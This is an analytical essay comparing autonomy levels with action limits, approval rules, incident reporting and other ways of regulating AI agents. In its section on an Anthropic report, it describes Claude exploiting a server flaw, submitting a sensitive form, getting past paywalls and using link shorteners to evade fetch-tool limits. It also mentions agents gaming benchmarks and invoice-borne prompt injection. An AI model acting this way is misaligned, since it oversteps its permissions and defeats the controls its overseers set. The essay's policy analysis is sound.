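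Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) last revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to do it. It adapts its degrees of human involvement from Feng and colleagues' levels but attaches no set of duties to any degree.

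IMDA lists autonomy among ten risk factors, as one that makes a mistake more likely. Other factors affect how harmful a mistake is, such as access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and whether anyone can reverse the change. IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

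Dayos, a business software company in the framework, applied these ideas by scoring each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer to approve the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

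The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, does sort its AI agents into five levels. Agents at the lower levels get quick approval, and those at the highest need software that enforces company policy while they run. But MSD's levels also depend on an agent's permissions and data, so they are closer to risk levels than to autonomy levels. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and neither gave an error rate.

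The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but it contains no scale for measuring autonomy. Most duties depend on what the system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it advises a recruiter or rejects people by itself.

Autonomy still matters in parts of the Act. Human oversight of a high-risk system must be proportionate to its risks, its "level of autonomy" and the context of use. This duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The European Commission can also consider a general-purpose model's autonomy when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

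Because the Act's definition is broad, it doesn't have to settle what counts as an agent, as a law written only for agents would. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that plans its own work but asks for approval before every step fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. If a law used OpenAI's wording, a developer might avoid it by adding approval requests.

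### How a level-based rule could fail

Lawmakers who expect agents to reach the levels in order might postpone rules for the highest level, or require developers to prove themselves at each level before moving to the next. Postponed rules would come too late for Claude Code, which even some new users already run without approvals. Requiring developers to go through every level would hold back simple system checks that are safe to run unsupervised. It would also produce misleading evidence, because an agent's good record under supervision may depend heavily on supervisors catching its mistakes.

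If one agent works at several levels of autonomy, a regulator has to choose which level counts. Dayos gives its agent the most independence where mistakes matter least, so a rule based on the agent's highest level would impose the strictest controls because of its work on passwords. A rule based on its lowest level would count the engineers' approval of repairs as supervision of everything else the agent does.

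If a rule relaxes a company's duties because a person approves each action, the company gets credit for supervision that the person may not be doing. Developers could easily add an approval button to obtain a lower level, much as carmakers do by declaring Level 2. IMDA's remedy is to track how often supervisors reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide.

A low rejection rate, however, could mean either that reviewers aren't checking carefully or that the agent makes few bad requests. A company could find out which by adding fake requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags.

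A single rule for Level 3 agents in all industries would assume that they carry much the same risk in each. Reavis left open whether healthcare and finance need separate scales, while IMDA lists an industry's tolerance for error first among its risk factors. A single start date could also come too late for programming, where some agents already run for hours, and years before many hospitals have any agents the rule would cover.

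### Alternatives to a level

The most direct alternative is to limit what an agent can do and where. A company would list the agent's tools, accounts and data, remove whatever the agent does not need, and enforce the list in software. IMDA prefers such limits to written instructions because the limits still apply if the agent forgets an instruction.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different rules for different actions. By default it reads files without asking, but it needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent, though CodeBuddy may ask again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. Rules for each action work less well for an agent that operates a computer through the screen, because a browser lets it do almost anything a person could do online. Its owner has to restrict which websites, accounts and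 network connections it can use instead.

Rules could also require human approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a person would review about one action in 125 and could give each more attention. Someone would first have to classify the actions, which can be hard. IMDA points out that a meeting is easy to move, but a changed record may be difficult to restore once it has led to a contract or a sale.

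Capability thresholds apply to the company that develops a model rather than the one that uses the agent. Safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat a model's ability to do certain long tasks alone, such as AI research, as a sign of greater risk. Enforcing such a threshold requires testing every important new model with tests that are hard to cheat. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a testing project whose creators warned that agents often use shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluators seldom detect these shortcuts.

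Feng and colleagues object to these thresholds for a different reason. Suppose one agent can earn money entirely by itself and another can do so after its user clicks "approve" once. The two are about equally dangerous, but a test of unaided work would put only the first above the threshold.

A regulator could instead ask for a documented safety argument, like the safety case that California requires from robotaxi companies. Such an argument can cover permissions, capability and supervision together, so it suits unusual systems. But the regulator would need reviewers who understand agents well enough to reject a bad argument, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

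Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, but they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Lawmakers would first have to define an incident, because agents have no obvious equivalent of an airbag inflating in a car crash. A payment to the wrong person, a loss of data or unauthorized entry into a system could all qualify. Companies would need logs detailed enough to detect these events. Companies that monitor their agents closely would report more incidents, so a simple count would make them look worse.

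Finally, regulators could collect figures on actual use, such as how many actions agents take without approval, how often people intervene and how often those interventions correct a real error. This is the only alternative that would show whether supervision works. But developers hold most of the data, and users' privacy limits what they can share. The robotaxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, which suggests that a regulator would need legal powers to get comparable figures.

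### One agent in three settings

Suppose a company has one agent draft emails, pay suppliers up to $500 at a time, and edit the live database behind the company's online shop. In each job the agent works by itself within set limits and asks a person when it reaches one, which is Level 3 in Reavis's scheme. The table uses invented costs and assumes that the agent takes 100 actions a day in each job and makes one mistake in every 1,000.

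| Job | Cost of one mistake | Expected loss per day | Cost of checking every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | $1 | $0.10 | Nothing extra, because the sender reads each draft anyway |
| Payments up to $500 | $300 | $30 | $67 a day, at one minute each and $40 an hour |
| Editing the live database | $20,000 | $2,000 | $400 a day, at three minutes each and $80 an hour |

A rule based on Reavis's levels would require all three jobs to have approval by a review board, limits that software enforces, a way to reach a person, and a log. That is far more than drafting needs, but it may be too little for the database, because an edit can be within the limits and still be wrong.

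While the agent only drafts email, an action-based rule would require the company to do little more than block it from sending. If the company later let the agent send messages by itself within set limits, the agent would still be Level 3, but its mistakes would reach customers. The rule would then require approval for at least the most important messages.

For payments, checking every action costs more than the mistakes do. But the $500 limit is not enough, because someone who hid instructions in an invoice might trick the agent into sending 100 payments of $500 in a day, or $50,000, without exceeding it. The rule should also require a daily spending cap and a list of approved suppliers. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company mentioned in IMDA's framework, has a similar arrangement for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources authorises the records the agent may use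 and a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything else.

For the database, an engineer's check is worth the cost if it catches more than one in five mistakes. An action-based rule would require that check, a trial run on a copy of the data, and a recent backup. Even with a backup, an edit may be hard to reverse. If someone notices a wrong price six hours after the agent entered it, restoring that morning's backup would also erase every order placed since then. The company therefore has to show how quickly it can find and repair an error.

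A company could give each job its own autonomy level, perhaps Level 1 for database work and Level 3 for payments, much as the SAE standard gives each feature of a car its own level. But to choose the levels, it would first have to consider how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is that the mistake could be undone. The levels would then be a convenient record of the company's decisions for an auditor, but they wouldn't have helped the company make those decisions.

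### The October 2026 report as a test

The behaviour described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) actually happened, so it tests these options better. The report describes four kinds of action by Anthropic's model Claude: it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got past restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

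*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the cases it describes in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Most followed a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

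An assigned level would have described part of this. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a Level 4 agent consults its user when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, while a Level 5 agent keeps trying or changes its approach. An agent certified at Level 4 that avoided a fee without asking would arguably have exceeded its level. But the definition of Level 5 includes working around obstacles, which covers both finding the same data free elsewhere and getting past the payment page. The level would not have distinguished the acceptable workaround from the unacceptable one.

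Carefully designed limits on actions would have covered more of the cases. A block on submitting forms to real websites would have covered the sensitive form. The fetching tool already had limits, but Claude got around them with short links that redirect to another address, so such a limit has to apply to the page the agent finally reaches as well as the address it requests. Nobody would have thought to forbid using the server's flaw, but restricting network access might have kept the agent from reaching the server.

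According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks that clearly stating the target, permitted actions and network limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the failures. It also expects people to give agents vague tasks every day, so it relies on training and automatic screening too. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This restricts the agents' operating domain without making them less independent, and it didn't require anyone to determine their autonomy level first.

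The report is an example of voluntary incident reporting, and it has the usual gaps. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A compulsory scheme could require a full, confidential account, along with the total number of actions the agents took, so that a regulator could calculate how often such behaviour occurs.

### The case for levels

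Levels have a practical advantage over all these alternatives because a person can read one in a few seconds. Reavis wanted them partly so that companies could describe their agents to boards, regulators and insurers in common terms. A buyer comparing ten products will not study ten lists of permissions, and a member of the public is even less likely to read a safety argument.

The alternatives also take more work. Suppose a company has 200 agents with 15 tools each. Spending ten minutes on the permissions for every tool would take 500 hours, while spending 20 minutes assigning each agent a level would take about 67. Reavis estimated, from surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations using agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy and no technical controls to enforce limits on it. If that is right, a rough scheme could prevent more harm than a precise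 one, provided companies are more likely to use it.

This is a good argument for using levels to decide which agents to examine first, as MSD does. A regulator with few staff could do the same, as long as it also examined any agent that can move money or delete records, whatever its level. Otherwise, it could overlook an agent whose level is low only because a tired employee approves everything it does.

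A label for buyers could combine the autonomy level with the most serious things the agent can do on its own: "Works alone within limits. Can pay up to $500. Cannot delete records." This would take little longer to read than a number and would be much harder to misunderstand. To set a price, an insurer would also need incident reports and records of use to work out how often such agents fail.
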